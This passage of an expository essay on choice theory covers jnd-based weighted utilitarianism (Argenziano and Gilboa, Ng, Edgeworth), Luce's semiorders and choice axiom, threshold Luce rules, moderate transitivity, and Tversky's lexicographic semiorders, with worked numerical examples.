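Goods can take the place of people too. In their 2017 paper, Argenziano and Gilboa consider one consumer who obeys Weber's law for each good, so that she notices a change in the amount xᵢ when ln xᵢ changes by more than δᵢ. Consistency becomes a condition called Separability: whether she notices a change in one good doesn't depend on how much she has of the others. The theorem then gives her utility as

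u(x) = Σ (1/δᵢ) ln xᵢ

on every jnd-grid, with a margin of 1. This is the logarithm of the Cobb–Douglas function, a product of powers that economists use as a standard example of consumer preferences.

Suppose a consumer's threshold is δ = 0.05 for bread and 0.10 for cheese, which correspond to Weber fractions of about 5.1% and 10.5%. Her utility is then 20 ln(bread) + 10 ln(cheese). If she already spends B on bread and C on cheese, an extra unit of money adds 20/B to her utility when spent on bread and 10/C when spent on cheese. She maximizes her utility when these are equal, so B = 2C, and she spends two-thirds of her budget on bread and one-third on cheese whatever the prices are. With a budget of 90, she spends 60 on bread and 30 on cheese.

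In the usual theory, exponents of 2 and 1 would describe the same consumer. Here they describe someone who notices only changes at least ten times as large on the logarithmic scale. The one-jnd margin also makes the prediction less precise. If the formula holds between grid points as well, spending anything from about 49 to 70 on bread gives a utility within one jnd of the best division, so she would see no reason to change. An economist who saw her spend 50 on bread and 40 on cheese couldn't conclude that the model was wrong.

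The product form, bread²⁰ × cheese¹⁰, does not represent these preferences with an additive margin. At one unit of each good, the product is 1, and a just-noticeable increase in bread raises it to about 2.72. At two units of each, the product is over a billion, so a fixed margin of 1.72 would imply that she notices a change in bread of less than one part in ten billion. The product represents her preferences only if the threshold is a ratio of about 2.72.

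Deriving a textbook function from a psychological law is elegant, but the evidence for Weber's law in the senses does not support the assumption the derivation needs. If her senses set the weights, someone who notices a 2% change in a lamp's brightness, but notices a change in the saltiness of soup only when it reaches 20%, would spend about nine times as much on lighting as on salt. The derivation needs thresholds of preference, and little is known about those. Separability is also doubtful, and Argenziano and Gilboa accept that it fails for goods that are complements or substitutes.

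A consumer's choices can show whether counting jnds gives the wrong comparison between goods. Suppose she can distinguish forty steps of quality in wine but only five steps between illness and health. If jnds add up across the two, she should prefer being ill with the best wine to being healthy with the worst. If she prefers being healthy with the worst wine, Separability is false for her. When the forty steps belong to one person and the five to another, nobody faces that choice, so no preference can show that the steps are unequal. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore treat Separability as a description for goods and as a moral principle for people.

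### How much Consistency assumes

A critic might say that Consistency assumes its conclusion, because it seems to contain the equality of jnds. This is partly right, and Argenziano and Gilboa say where the assumption enters. The "if" half of the axiom requires society to agree when a person notices an improvement and nobody else is affected. Almost any moral view accepts that, and many kinds of social utility satisfy it, including one that counts Jim's jnds double.

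The "only if" half requires society to ignore any change that the person affected doesn't notice. The axiom therefore excludes a planner who counts Jim's jnds double, because she would react if Jim gained three-quarters of a jnd, which he wouldn't notice. Someone who gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off would reject the axiom for the same reason. The axiom doesn't openly assume addition, so it is a real discovery that addition follows.

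A planner can read figures as finely as she likes, so it is unclear why society should ignore differences that individuals fail to notice. Argenziano and Gilboa interpret society's indifference as a judgement that two allocations are "too close to be worth worrying about", as when a tax office rounds returns to whole amounts. But their axiom doesn't let society ignore every difference that individuals fail to notice. If two people can each have a utility of 0, 0.7 or 1.4, measured in their own jnds, each notices a difference of 1.4 but not one of 0.7. Writing the two utilities as a pair, Consistency implies that society prefers (1.4, 1.4) to (0, 1.4), and (0, 1.4) to (0, 0). The third semiorder condition then requires any other allocation to be noticeably worse than (1.4, 1.4) or noticeably better than (0, 0). So society must prefer (1.4, 1.4) to (0.7, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0), although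 neither person notices either difference.

That may be the right result, since a loss too small for anyone to notice can matter when a million people suffer it. But it weakens the case for the axiom, because a planner who counts unnoticed losses when many people share them needs some further reason to disregard them when only one person bears them.

Argenziano and Gilboa mention an alternative: give society a weak order and assume directly that it doesn't matter who receives an improvement of exactly one jnd. This version has no social threshold to explain. The assumption that everyone's jnds count equally is also explicit, so anyone who doubts it will reject this version at once.

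### Ng's argument from majorities

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same sum in 1975 from finite sensibility, his term for people's inability to detect very small differences. His *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024) gives a short version of the argument. Under its axiom, the Weak Majority Preference Criterion, social welfare is higher in x than in y if nobody prefers y to x and at least half the people prefer x to y. Ng adds a clause for odd numbers of people. The criterion lets noticed gains for one half outweigh unnoticed losses for the other.

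Now suppose that half the people gain exactly one jnd and the others lose exactly one. If the gains were any larger, the gainers would notice them and welfare would rise. If the losses were any larger, the losers would notice them and welfare would fall. Assuming that welfare changes continuously, it must stay the same. Ng applies this twice, with a different half gaining the second time:

| Change in utility, in jnds | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
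|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the second change | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so moving two jnds from person 4 to person 1 doesn't either. Since any two people could be in those positions, social welfare depends only on the total number of jnds.

Argenziano and Gilboa find this less convincing than their own derivation. They think that counting the people on each side comes close to assuming addition. They also object that Ng's criterion counts it as an improvement to take a cent from one person, who doesn't notice, and give it to another who does. They detect "a feeling of deception" in such transfers. In a 2024 reply, Ng answers that every vote involves counting people. He adds that his criterion doesn't justify collecting a cent from everybody to make one person rich, because at least half the people must notice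 a gain. He also argues that the transfer between two people would count as an improvement under Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum.

Ng's last point isn't quite right. Suppose one person gains 1.4 jnds and another loses 0.7. On Ng's criterion, welfare rises. In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, if the sum holds between grid points, social utility rises by only 0.7 of society's own margin, so society is indifferent. The two theories give the same total but differ on which changes society should prefer.

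For the larger scheme, summing jnds gives a sensible answer because the sum includes losses too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a million people with 50,000 each and a Weber fraction of 2% all give one cent to the same neighbour, who also has 50,000. The neighbour gains about 9.2 jnds and the donors together lose about 10.1, so the sum is against the scheme. If the neighbour had started with 10,000, he would gain 35 jnds, and the sum would favour the scheme whether or not it involved deception.

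Argenziano and Gilboa speak of weighted utilitarianism and Ng of unweighted, but Ng shows that this is only a choice of units, since his utility functions set everyone's jnd to 1. His more substantial objection is that Consistency makes sense only if people care about nothing but their own private goods. If one person's smoking bothers her neighbour, holding the neighbour's bundle fixed doesn't hold his utility fixed. Ng would hold other people's utilities fixed instead. This still yields a sum of utilities, but market data can no longer supply the comparisons. Even for private goods, he expects that researchers would need experiments, because market data are too coarse to reveal jnds.

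### Whether finer discrimination should earn more

Maximising the sum favours whoever discriminates more finely. If two people had thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 for money, the planner would divide 90 between them as 60 and 30. In the parking example, the person with the smaller jnd is also the one who needs help, so the result matches most people's sympathies. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that in other cases the result can seem "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous". In their example, a connoisseur and a layperson share one excellent bottle of wine and one ordinary one. The connoisseur can tell the wines apart by many jnds and the layperson can't, so maximising the sum gives the connoisseur the better bottle.

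Edgeworth welcomed conclusions of this kind. In *The Hedonical Calculus*, a person has a greater capacity for happiness if she gets more pleasure from the same means and from the same increase in means, and the more capable should receive more. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces the idea to an 1877 book in which Edgeworth gave each being the pleasure function k(f(y) − f(β)), where y is the stimulus, β the lowest level that gives any pleasure, and k the capacity for pleasure. If f is a logarithm, this function has the same form as a count of jnds, with k in place of 1/δ. Edgeworth made k depend on a being's place in evolution. He denied that Mr. Pongo, a celebrated gorilla, should "count for one", and he ranked the cultivated man above the pauper. Baccini argues that the inequality was built into the theory from the beginning,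 and that its scientific form made existing hierarchies of race, sex and class look natural.

The mathematics does not require Edgeworth's rankings. He assumed people's capacities for pleasure, whereas an experimenter could measure jnds, and the measurements might not favour the educated or the rich. Under Weber's law, a poor person notices smaller sums. Still, if illness or long hardship had left someone unable to notice small improvements, that person would receive less under the theory.

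Argenziano and Gilboa reply that tastes can be trained. They think the wine verdict seems unfair because the connoisseur probably acquired her palate because she could afford good wine, and they add a second period to capture this. Drinking good wine in the first period makes a person more sensitive to it in the second. In that model, they write, the less sensitive person should get some of the good wine from the start, so that society later has two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one.

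Whether the layperson should get a bottle depends on how well he learns. Suppose that two good bottles are available in each period, that the connoisseur's sensitivity is fixed at 10 and that the layperson's starts at 0. If drinking could eventually raise the layperson's sensitivity to 30, giving him one of the first two bottles increases the total over both periods from 22 jnds to about 28. If it could raise his sensitivity only to 10, the connoisseur should have all four bottles. More periods would help the layperson, as Argenziano and Gilboa note, but a person who can't learn at all still gets nothing. The reply makes fairness to him depend on how many jnds he could come to produce, but most people would want to give him a fair share for other reasons.

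Ng argues that favouring the worse off is sound when applied to income, because an extra dollar gives a poor person more utility than it gives a rich person. In his view, counting utility in jnds already allows for this, so giving extra weight to people with low utility discounts the rich twice. This argument is persuasive if a jnd is the same amount of welfare for everyone, which is disputed.

### Faked and shifting jnds

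If people with smaller jnds get more weight, they have a reason to exaggerate their sensitivity. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that this is hard to do, because a person can pretend to be less sensitive than she is, which would lower her weight, but can't pass a test of discrimination that is beyond her senses. This works for blind tastings but not where people can see or count the difference, as they can with money. In its parking example, Bob knows that the distant space is two steps up, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that he could claim a "huge mental cost" from climbing them. It suggests that a planner could assign utility functions to people without relying on their reports, much as governments do when they give benefits to the poor or treatment to the sick. That is a reasonable way to run a welfare system, but it gives up the claim that choices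 alone are enough to compare utility between people.

Even when people respond honestly, their jnds depend on how the experimenter measures them. Suppose two people have equally sharp senses, but one loses concentration on a tenth of trials and guesses. At the usual 75% criterion, her jnd is larger and her weight is 88% of the other person's. At a 90% criterion, her weight falls to 80%. At 95%, her jnd is infinite and her weight is zero, because her guesses keep her from ever being right that often. If everyone's S-shaped curve had the same form, changing the criterion would multiply all jnds by the same factor and leave relative weights unchanged. Otherwise, the planner's choice of criterion partly determines who gets more.

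## The view that discrimination is a matter of probability

A planner who counts jnds has to pick a criterion, but she could avoid that choice by working with the whole psychometric function. On this view, a larger difference in utility makes a person more likely to choose the better option, and the jnd summarises those probabilities. There is no smallest difference that a person notices. Luce took up this view in a 1958 article, "A Probabilistic Theory of Utility", and a short 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*.

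The article deals with gambles, where a person can waver both about which prize she prefers and about which event is more likely. Suppose two gambles each offer a holiday or a bicycle. The first gives her the holiday if it rains tomorrow, the second gives her the holiday if her team wins, and both give her the bicycle otherwise. She takes the first gamble if she prefers the holiday and thinks rain more likely than a win, but also if she prefers the bicycle and thinks rain less likely. Luce assumed that the two judgements vary independently. If she prefers the holiday on 80% of occasions and thinks rain more likely on 90%, she takes the first gamble with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, so her choice between the gambles is less consistent than either judgement.

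### The choice axiom

Luce built the 1959 book on a single assumption about menus. Suppose that A is a menu, B is a smaller menu inside it, and a is an option in B. In the notation of *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), the choice axiom is

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

The chance of choosing a from the whole menu equals the chance that the choice falls somewhere in B, times the chance of choosing a when only B is on offer. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of beating every other, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number v such that a person chooses x from a menu with probability v(x) divided by the sum of v over the menu. For a pair of options, she chooses x over y with probability

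v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

If v is 6 for tea, 3 for coffee and 1 for water, she picks tea from the full menu 60% of the time. She picks tea or coffee from that menu 90% of the time, and when offered only those two, she picks tea two times in three. Since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, the axiom holds.

Luce's choice axiom makes precise predictions that a semiorder can't. If the odds of choosing tea over coffee are 2 to 1, they stay 2 to 1 whatever else is on the menu. Odds also multiply along a chain. If someone chooses x over y 75% of the time and y over z 75% of the time, each at odds of 3 to 1, the axiom predicts that they will choose x over z at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

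*An economist and a psychologist form a line* reports an experiment on judging the lengths of lines, in which the odds of choosing one line over another stayed the same when the menu changed. The errors also fitted a Gumbel distribution better than the normal distribution of Fechner's curve, and adding independent Gumbel errors to ln v produces Luce's formula exactly. But lines differ only in length, and the axiom has more trouble with options that are alike in some ways and different in others. Debreu gave the classic example in 1960. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording 60% of the time, and is evenly split between two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Under the axiom, adding the second Beethoven recording to the menu cuts Debussy's share from 60% to 43%. In reality, the listener would mostly choose the second Beethoven recording in place of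 the first.

### A semiorder for every cut-off

Luce's second theory contains his first. Set u = ln v, and the probability of choosing x over y becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the logistic curve, and it depends only on the difference in utility. Now pick a cut-off π above one half, and count a person as preferring x to y when she chooses x more than π of the time. That happens exactly when

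u(x) − u(y) > ln(π/(1 − π)).

The right-hand side is a fixed margin, so these preferences form a semiorder. Any other increasing curve that depends only on the difference would also give a semiorder, with a different margin.

If v is a power of some quantity, v(S) = S^β, then Weber's law holds exactly. The odds of choosing T over S are (T/S)^β, and they pass π/(1 − π) when T exceeds S by a fixed percentage:

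k = (π/(1 − π))^(1/β) − 1.

With an exponent of 10, the figures are:

| Cut-off π | Margin in u | Weber fraction k |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 24.6% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 58.3% |

An exponent of 10 means that doubling the quantity multiplies v by 1,024. The value v measures how reliably the person picks the option, not how good the option feels.

If Luce's coffee drinker has an exponent of about 11.5 on the amount of sugar, his Weber fraction is 10% at the 75% cut-off. He then chooses cup 0 over cup 8 about 71% of the time, cup 8 over cup 16 about 70%, and cup 0 over cup 16 about 85%. With a 75% cut-off, he counts as indifferent in the first two pairs but not the third, so his indifference is intransitive. With a 60% cut-off, he counts as preferring the less sweet cup in all three pairs. If indifference means choosing each option exactly half the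 time, it is transitive, because it requires equal values of v. On the probabilistic view, then, intransitive indifference results from the researcher's choice of cut-off, and Luce's original argument against transitivity fails.

The probabilities also determine the size of utility differences smaller than a jnd, which a single semiorder leaves open, because the same u serves for every cut-off. The coffee buyer, for example, does not notice the step from 100 to 106 g or the step from 106 to 112 g. With logistic errors and the same 10% Weber fraction, she would choose the heavier bag 66.2% of the time in the first pair and 65.4% in the second. The researcher would need about 26,000 choices on each pair to detect that difference at two standard errors, so the extra information is available in principle but impractical to collect from a shopper.

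### Whether a person may answer "same"

Experimenters who studied the senses had practical reasons for preferring probabilities. Many early experiments allowed a third answer, "same", next to "heavier" and "lighter". Later experimenters largely dropped it because people used it inconsistently. Some volunteers said "same" often and others almost never, and how often a volunteer said it changed with her mood or a remark from the experimenter.

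A simple model shows how much this can distort the results. If the volunteer with a jnd of 2 g says "same" whenever two weights feel less than 1 g apart, she will say it for 26% of identical pairs. If she becomes more cautious and says it whenever they feel less than 3 g apart, the figure rises to 69%, though her ability to tell weights apart hasn't changed. Her caution has no effect if she has to choose one weight every time, which is why forced choice became the standard method. A semiorder built from "same" answers would have a margin that depends on the volunteer's caution.

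The reply is that a theory of preference has a different purpose from a theory of discrimination. People do say that they don't mind which of two things they get, and they act on it by taking whichever is nearer or letting a friend decide. Forced choice doesn't record that answer. Luce's first theory is still used to represent it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a guide to estimating utility functions from people's statements, uses the pair (u, δ) to represent someone who reports no noticeable difference between two items. This seems a good reason to record the answer, but not much of a reason to expect a constant δ, since the margin will vary if the reports are unstable.

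Economists who work with choice data mostly keep an exact point of indifference and add noise around it. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), each person has a value at which she is indifferent between an option X and an amount y. She takes y when it exceeds that value plus a random error that averages zero. When she states a value for X instead of choosing, a separate error applies, and the paper investigates whether one stable preference underlies both tasks. Suppose her true value for X is 40 and she is offered X or 45. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10, she takes the 45 about 69% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, she takes it about 84% of the time. At the 75% criterion her jnd is 6.7 in the first case and 3.4 in the second, although her preference is the same. In this model the jnd describes the noise in a task, so it would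 be odd to weigh people's interests by it.

### Horan's threshold Luce rule

Horan (2018) argues in *Threshold Luce Rules* that each of Luce's theories is weak where the other is strong. He points out that a semiorder doesn't specify what a person does when she is indifferent, while under the choice axiom even a hopeless option always has some chance of being chosen. The second problem gets worse as the menu grows. If one good option has v = 1 and a thousand bad ones have v = 0.001 each, a person who follows the axiom chooses a bad one half the time.

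In Horan's rule, each option has a range of utilities and a single value v within it, and options with higher values have higher ranges. The person first eliminates any option whose range lies wholly below that of another option on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to v.

In a special case that Echenique and Saito studied, one option eliminates another when its v is more than a fixed multiple of the other's. Let the multiple be 3, and suppose three options have values of 8, 4 and 2:

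| Menu | Choice axiom alone | Threshold Luce rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |
| 4 and 2 | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |
| 8 and 2 | 80%, 20% | 100%, 0% |
| 8, 4 and 2 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 67%, 33%, 0% |

The first stage is a semiorder. The person always chooses 8 over 2 but wavers between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 2.

Horan proved that a person's choices fit some rule of this kind exactly when they satisfy two conditions from Luce's 1959 book. One is the choice axiom in its original form, including a clause that later writers usually omit. This clause says that if a person never chooses x over some other option on the menu, removing x doesn't affect her choices among the rest. The other condition is a form of transitivity. If she chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, and one of these choices is certain, then she always chooses x over z. Luce had conjectured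 that this second condition was necessary for a one-dimensional scale of utility, and on one natural reading, Horan's theorem proves the conjecture. The published version, *Stochastic semi-orders* (2021), presents the result as unifying Luce's two theories.

Choices determine the semiorder completely, since x eliminates y exactly when the person never takes y over x. They determine v, up to a constant factor, only among options connected by a chain of uncertain choices. In the example, the person always chooses the option with value 8 over the one with value 2, so that pair doesn't reveal the ratio of their values. The researcher can still find the ratio by multiplying the odds of the first option over the middle one by the odds of the middle one over the last, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. In practice, she also has to work with whichever menus she observes. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice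 Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) addresses this problem for Luce's rule by allowing any collection of menus, and it also allows zero probabilities.

The rule brings back the sharp threshold that the probabilistic view was meant to remove. With a multiple of 3, a person takes the worse option 25% of the time when the ratio is exactly 3 and never when it is slightly more, a drop that no psychometric function shows. With a multiple of 99, the drop is from 1% to zero, which is believable, but then the semiorder covers only differences that a person practically never gets wrong, and these are much larger than a jnd at 75%. It would also be very hard to confirm that errors stop completely, because someone whose true error rate is 3% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 trials.

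### When utility differences are not enough

A cut-off gives a fixed margin on one scale only if probability depends on the utility difference alone. Suppose a woman makes repeated choices between four holidays, A to D, and chooses the one in the row over the one in the column this often:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| B | | 72% | 85% |
| C | | | 60% |

Her choices look orderly, since the ranking is clear and she is most consistent about the holidays furthest apart in it. With a cut-off of 65%, she prefers A to B and is indifferent between C and D, so the gap in utility from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D. With a cut-off of 80%, she prefers B to D and is indifferent between A and C, so the gap from B to D must be larger than the gap from A to C. Both of these gaps include the gap from B to C, so the gap from C to D must be larger than the gap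 from A to B, which contradicts the first result. Each cut-off gives a semiorder, but no single u represents both. The number of jnds between two holidays therefore depends on the cut-off, and changing the cut-off does more than rescale these numbers by a constant factor.

Her choices do satisfy strong transitivity, which means that if she chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, she chooses x over z at least as often as she makes either of those choices. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, reviews evidence that real choices often fail even this condition. In a 1969 experiment, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates split evenly between them. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape but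 only 67% of the time against the other. With a cut-off of 75%, they can tell the larger rectangle from one of the two equal ones but not from the other. Indirect ranking would then put one of the equal rectangles above the other.

Sometimes no useful cut-off gives a semiorder. He and Natenzon retell an example of Savage's in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle it, although the child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the plain one. Suppose there is also a second pony with a nicer saddle, which the child always takes over the plain pony, and that the child chooses either bicycle over either pony, or the reverse, no more than 55% of the time. At any cut-off from 55% up to certainty, this is the pattern of two separate arrows that the second semiorder condition forbids.

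The remedy in He and Natenzon is to divide the difference in utility by how different the options are:

p(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here F is an increasing curve and d is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. For the rectangles, with a logistic F, the pair with unlike shapes has to be about 2.4 times as far apart as the pair with similar shapes. The threshold for a cut-off π becomes d(x, y) times a constant, so the jnd in utility varies from pair to pair.

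This might seem to allow anything, but the triangle inequality limits it. Suppose u(x) exceeds u(y) by a, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by b. The distance from x to z is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z), so the strength of preference for x over z is at least

(a + b) / (d(x, y) + d(y, z)).

This is a weighted average of a/d(x, y) and b/d(y, z), so it is no smaller than the smaller of them. The probability that the person chooses x over z must therefore be at least the smaller of the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z. Halff, who proposed the formula in 1976, proved this. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse for a very slightly stricter version of this condition, called moderate transitivity. If choices on a finite set satisfy it, they fit the formula for some u, d and F.

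Moderate transitivity held in their other examples, where strong transitivity failed. Caltech students chose one lottery 95% of the time against a safer lottery and only 78% against a riskier one, though the experimenters had tuned the safer and riskier lotteries to be equally attractive. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred male B to male A 63% of the time, A to C 84% and B to C 69%. Moderate transitivity is still restrictive. With five options whose choice probabilities all differ, it permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of those probabilities allowed by weak transitivity, which requires only that a majority preference for x over y and for y over z implies one for x over z. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses moderate transitivity to help prove that, even when options can be hard to compare, improving an option never makes it less likely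 to be chosen over another, provided people are most reliable when one option is better in every respect.

### One person's probabilities or a crowd's

Much of this evidence comes from pooling many people's choices, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how misleading that can be. If 60% of choices favour A over B, everyone may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A. In one experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. That violates strong transitivity, and it might suggest that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the same figures result if everyone has a fixed ranking and never wavers:

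| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Differences between people couldn't explain figures of 90%, 90% and 60%, because no mixture of people who each choose by utility alone would produce them. Si built a statistical test on this idea and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the choices better than the difficulty of the comparisons did. Differences between people could also explain the rectangle results. If half the inmates saw the third, slightly larger rectangle as largest and the unlike one as smallest, and the other half were split in the right proportions among three other fixed rankings, the group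 would produce exactly 85%, 67% and 50%.

Pooling can also produce the S-shaped curve. If a hundred people each have a sharp threshold at a slightly different place, their combined answers rise smoothly, as do the answers of one person whose sharp threshold drifts from trial to trial. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence against sharp thresholds than it seems. But a drifting threshold isn't the fixed margin that a semiorder requires, and the researcher still needs probabilities to describe how it moves.

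## The view that thresholds apply to attributes, not to overall utility

In most of the theories so far, a person works out what each option is worth to her overall, and a threshold or some noise then affects how she compares the totals. But someone choosing between two flats may never form a total. She may look at the rents, decide that 800 and 810 are near enough the same, and go on to compare the bedrooms. She is ignoring a small difference in rent, so a threshold on her overall liking for the flats would misdescribe her choice.

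In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky gave this idea its standard form, the lexicographic semiorder. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. Tversky's rule uses attributes in place of letters, and treats two values of the first attribute as matching when they differ by no more than a threshold ε:

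- If the options differ by more than ε on the first attribute, choose the one that is better on it.
- Otherwise, choose the one that is better on the second attribute.

His illustration is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable and so ignores differences of up to 3 IQ points. Suppose she has three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
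|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 120 | 6 |
| Tom | 123 | 4 |
| Nina | 126 | 2 |

The employer ignores the 3-point difference between Ruth and Tom and chooses Ruth for her experience. She chooses Tom over Nina for the same reason. But Nina scores 6 points more than Ruth, so she chooses Nina over Ruth, and the employer's strict preferences form a cycle.

Luce's semiorder rules out this cycle because strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. So does an interval order, where the margin varies, for the same reason. Luce's choice axiom and the formula of He and Natenzon also rule it out, since both make a person's majority choices transitive. On Tversky's view, the limited precision that makes indifference intransitive can also make preference cyclic, so an experiment can distinguish his theory from Luce's semiorder.

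### Tversky's gambles

Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s had looked for violations of transitivity in preferences and found nothing significant. Tversky designed gambles that should produce them:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
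| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A difference of 25 cents was therefore easy to see, while a difference of 1/24 in the chance was easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the two chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and made each choice 20 times. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had some cycle of majority choices, always in the predicted direction, and for five of them a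 statistical test rejected transitivity. When Tversky interviewed the subjects, one described the lexicographic rule almost exactly. He didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure.

Choosing subjects in advance is a fair way to show that cycles can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are. Tversky therefore gave three sets of gambles to 36 new, unselected students. Thirteen met the preliminary criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, as one would expect if a threshold applied to chances.

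He also asked students to choose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He used a first session to estimate the smallest gap in intellectual ability that settled each student's choice, then built applicant profiles around that gap. These thresholds ranged from 6 to 24 percentile points. Among the 15 students he selected, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle. The best-fitting transitive model implied 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder implied 30%.

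### Cycles without ignoring anything

A lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case of what Tversky called the additive difference model. The person takes the difference between x and y on each attribute, applies a function φ that determines how much a difference of that size counts, and adds up the results. She prefers x when

Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) > 0.

If every φ is linear, this is the same as comparing total utilities. If some φ is nearly flat around zero, small differences on that attribute have little effect on the choice. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, preferences of this kind are transitive only when every φ is linear. With two attributes, transitivity allows the functions to be nonlinear, but they must be the same apart from a change of unit.

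The theorem means that preferences can form a cycle even when a person ignores no information. Suppose someone rates three flats for location, size and light as (5, 3, 0), (0, 5, 3) and (3, 0, 5), and squares each difference, so large differences count for more. The first flat beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by 25 points to 13. All three have the same total rating. A cycle alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold caused it. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which a good attribute can make up for a bad one with accounts in which it can't.

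### Similar chances and similar prizes

Tversky's rule needs an order of importance among the attributes. The rule Rubinstein proposed in *Similarity and decision-making under risk* (1988) does not. His model covers gambles that give a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing. If one gamble has both the bigger prize and the better chance, the person takes it. If not, she considers whether the two chances are similar and whether the two prizes are. If only the chances are similar, she takes the gamble with the bigger prize, and if only the prizes are similar, she takes the one with the better chance. If both or neither are similar, the choice depends on some further rule that the model does not specify. Aizpurua, Nieto and Uriarte credit Rubinstein with the first use of similarity in economics.

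Rubinstein wanted to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility can't explain. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky tested in 1979, most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility the preference shouldn't change. In Rubinstein's model, 20% and 25% are similar, so people choose the larger prize. Certainty and 80% are not similar, so the model allows people to take the safe option.

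Two numbers can be similar because their ratio is close to 1, as in Weber's law, or because the difference between them is small. If people judged probabilities only by their ratio, the explanation would fail, since 20% and 25% have the same ratio as 80% and 100%. Either both pairs would be similar, and people would take the 4,000 each time, or neither would be, and the model would not predict a choice. The explanation therefore needs people to respond to the difference, which is 5 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. A ratio rule may still suit the prizes, much as people often judge a discount relative to the price.

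### What lexicographic choice rules out

When someone's preferences form a cycle, no option in the cycle is best if she has to choose among all of them at once. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extended Tversky's rule to such choices. The person takes her criteria in order, and at each one discards every option that another remaining option beats by more than the threshold. She stops when one option is left. Faced with all three applicants, the employer discards Ruth, who is 6 points behind Nina, and then chooses Tom over Nina for his experience. If Nina withdraws, the employer hires Ruth instead.

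Tversky thought the lexicographic semiorder too restrictive for many situations. But Manzini and Mariotti found that, with no limit on the number of criteria, it can fit any pattern of pairwise choices. Each option gets its own criterion, which rates that option good, every option it beats bad, and everything else neutral. Only a gap between good and bad exceeds the threshold, so the rule picks the observed winner from each pair. An experiment with pairs of options therefore tests the theory only if the experimenter fixes the attributes beforehand.

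Choices from larger menus do restrict it. Suppose someone chooses x over y and x over z, but chooses y when all three are available. Consider the first criterion that eliminates anything from the three. It can't eliminate y, because she ends up choosing y. If it eliminated x because of y or z, x would have lost to that option in a pair. If it eliminated only z, she would be left with x and y and would choose x. So no list of criteria can produce her choices.

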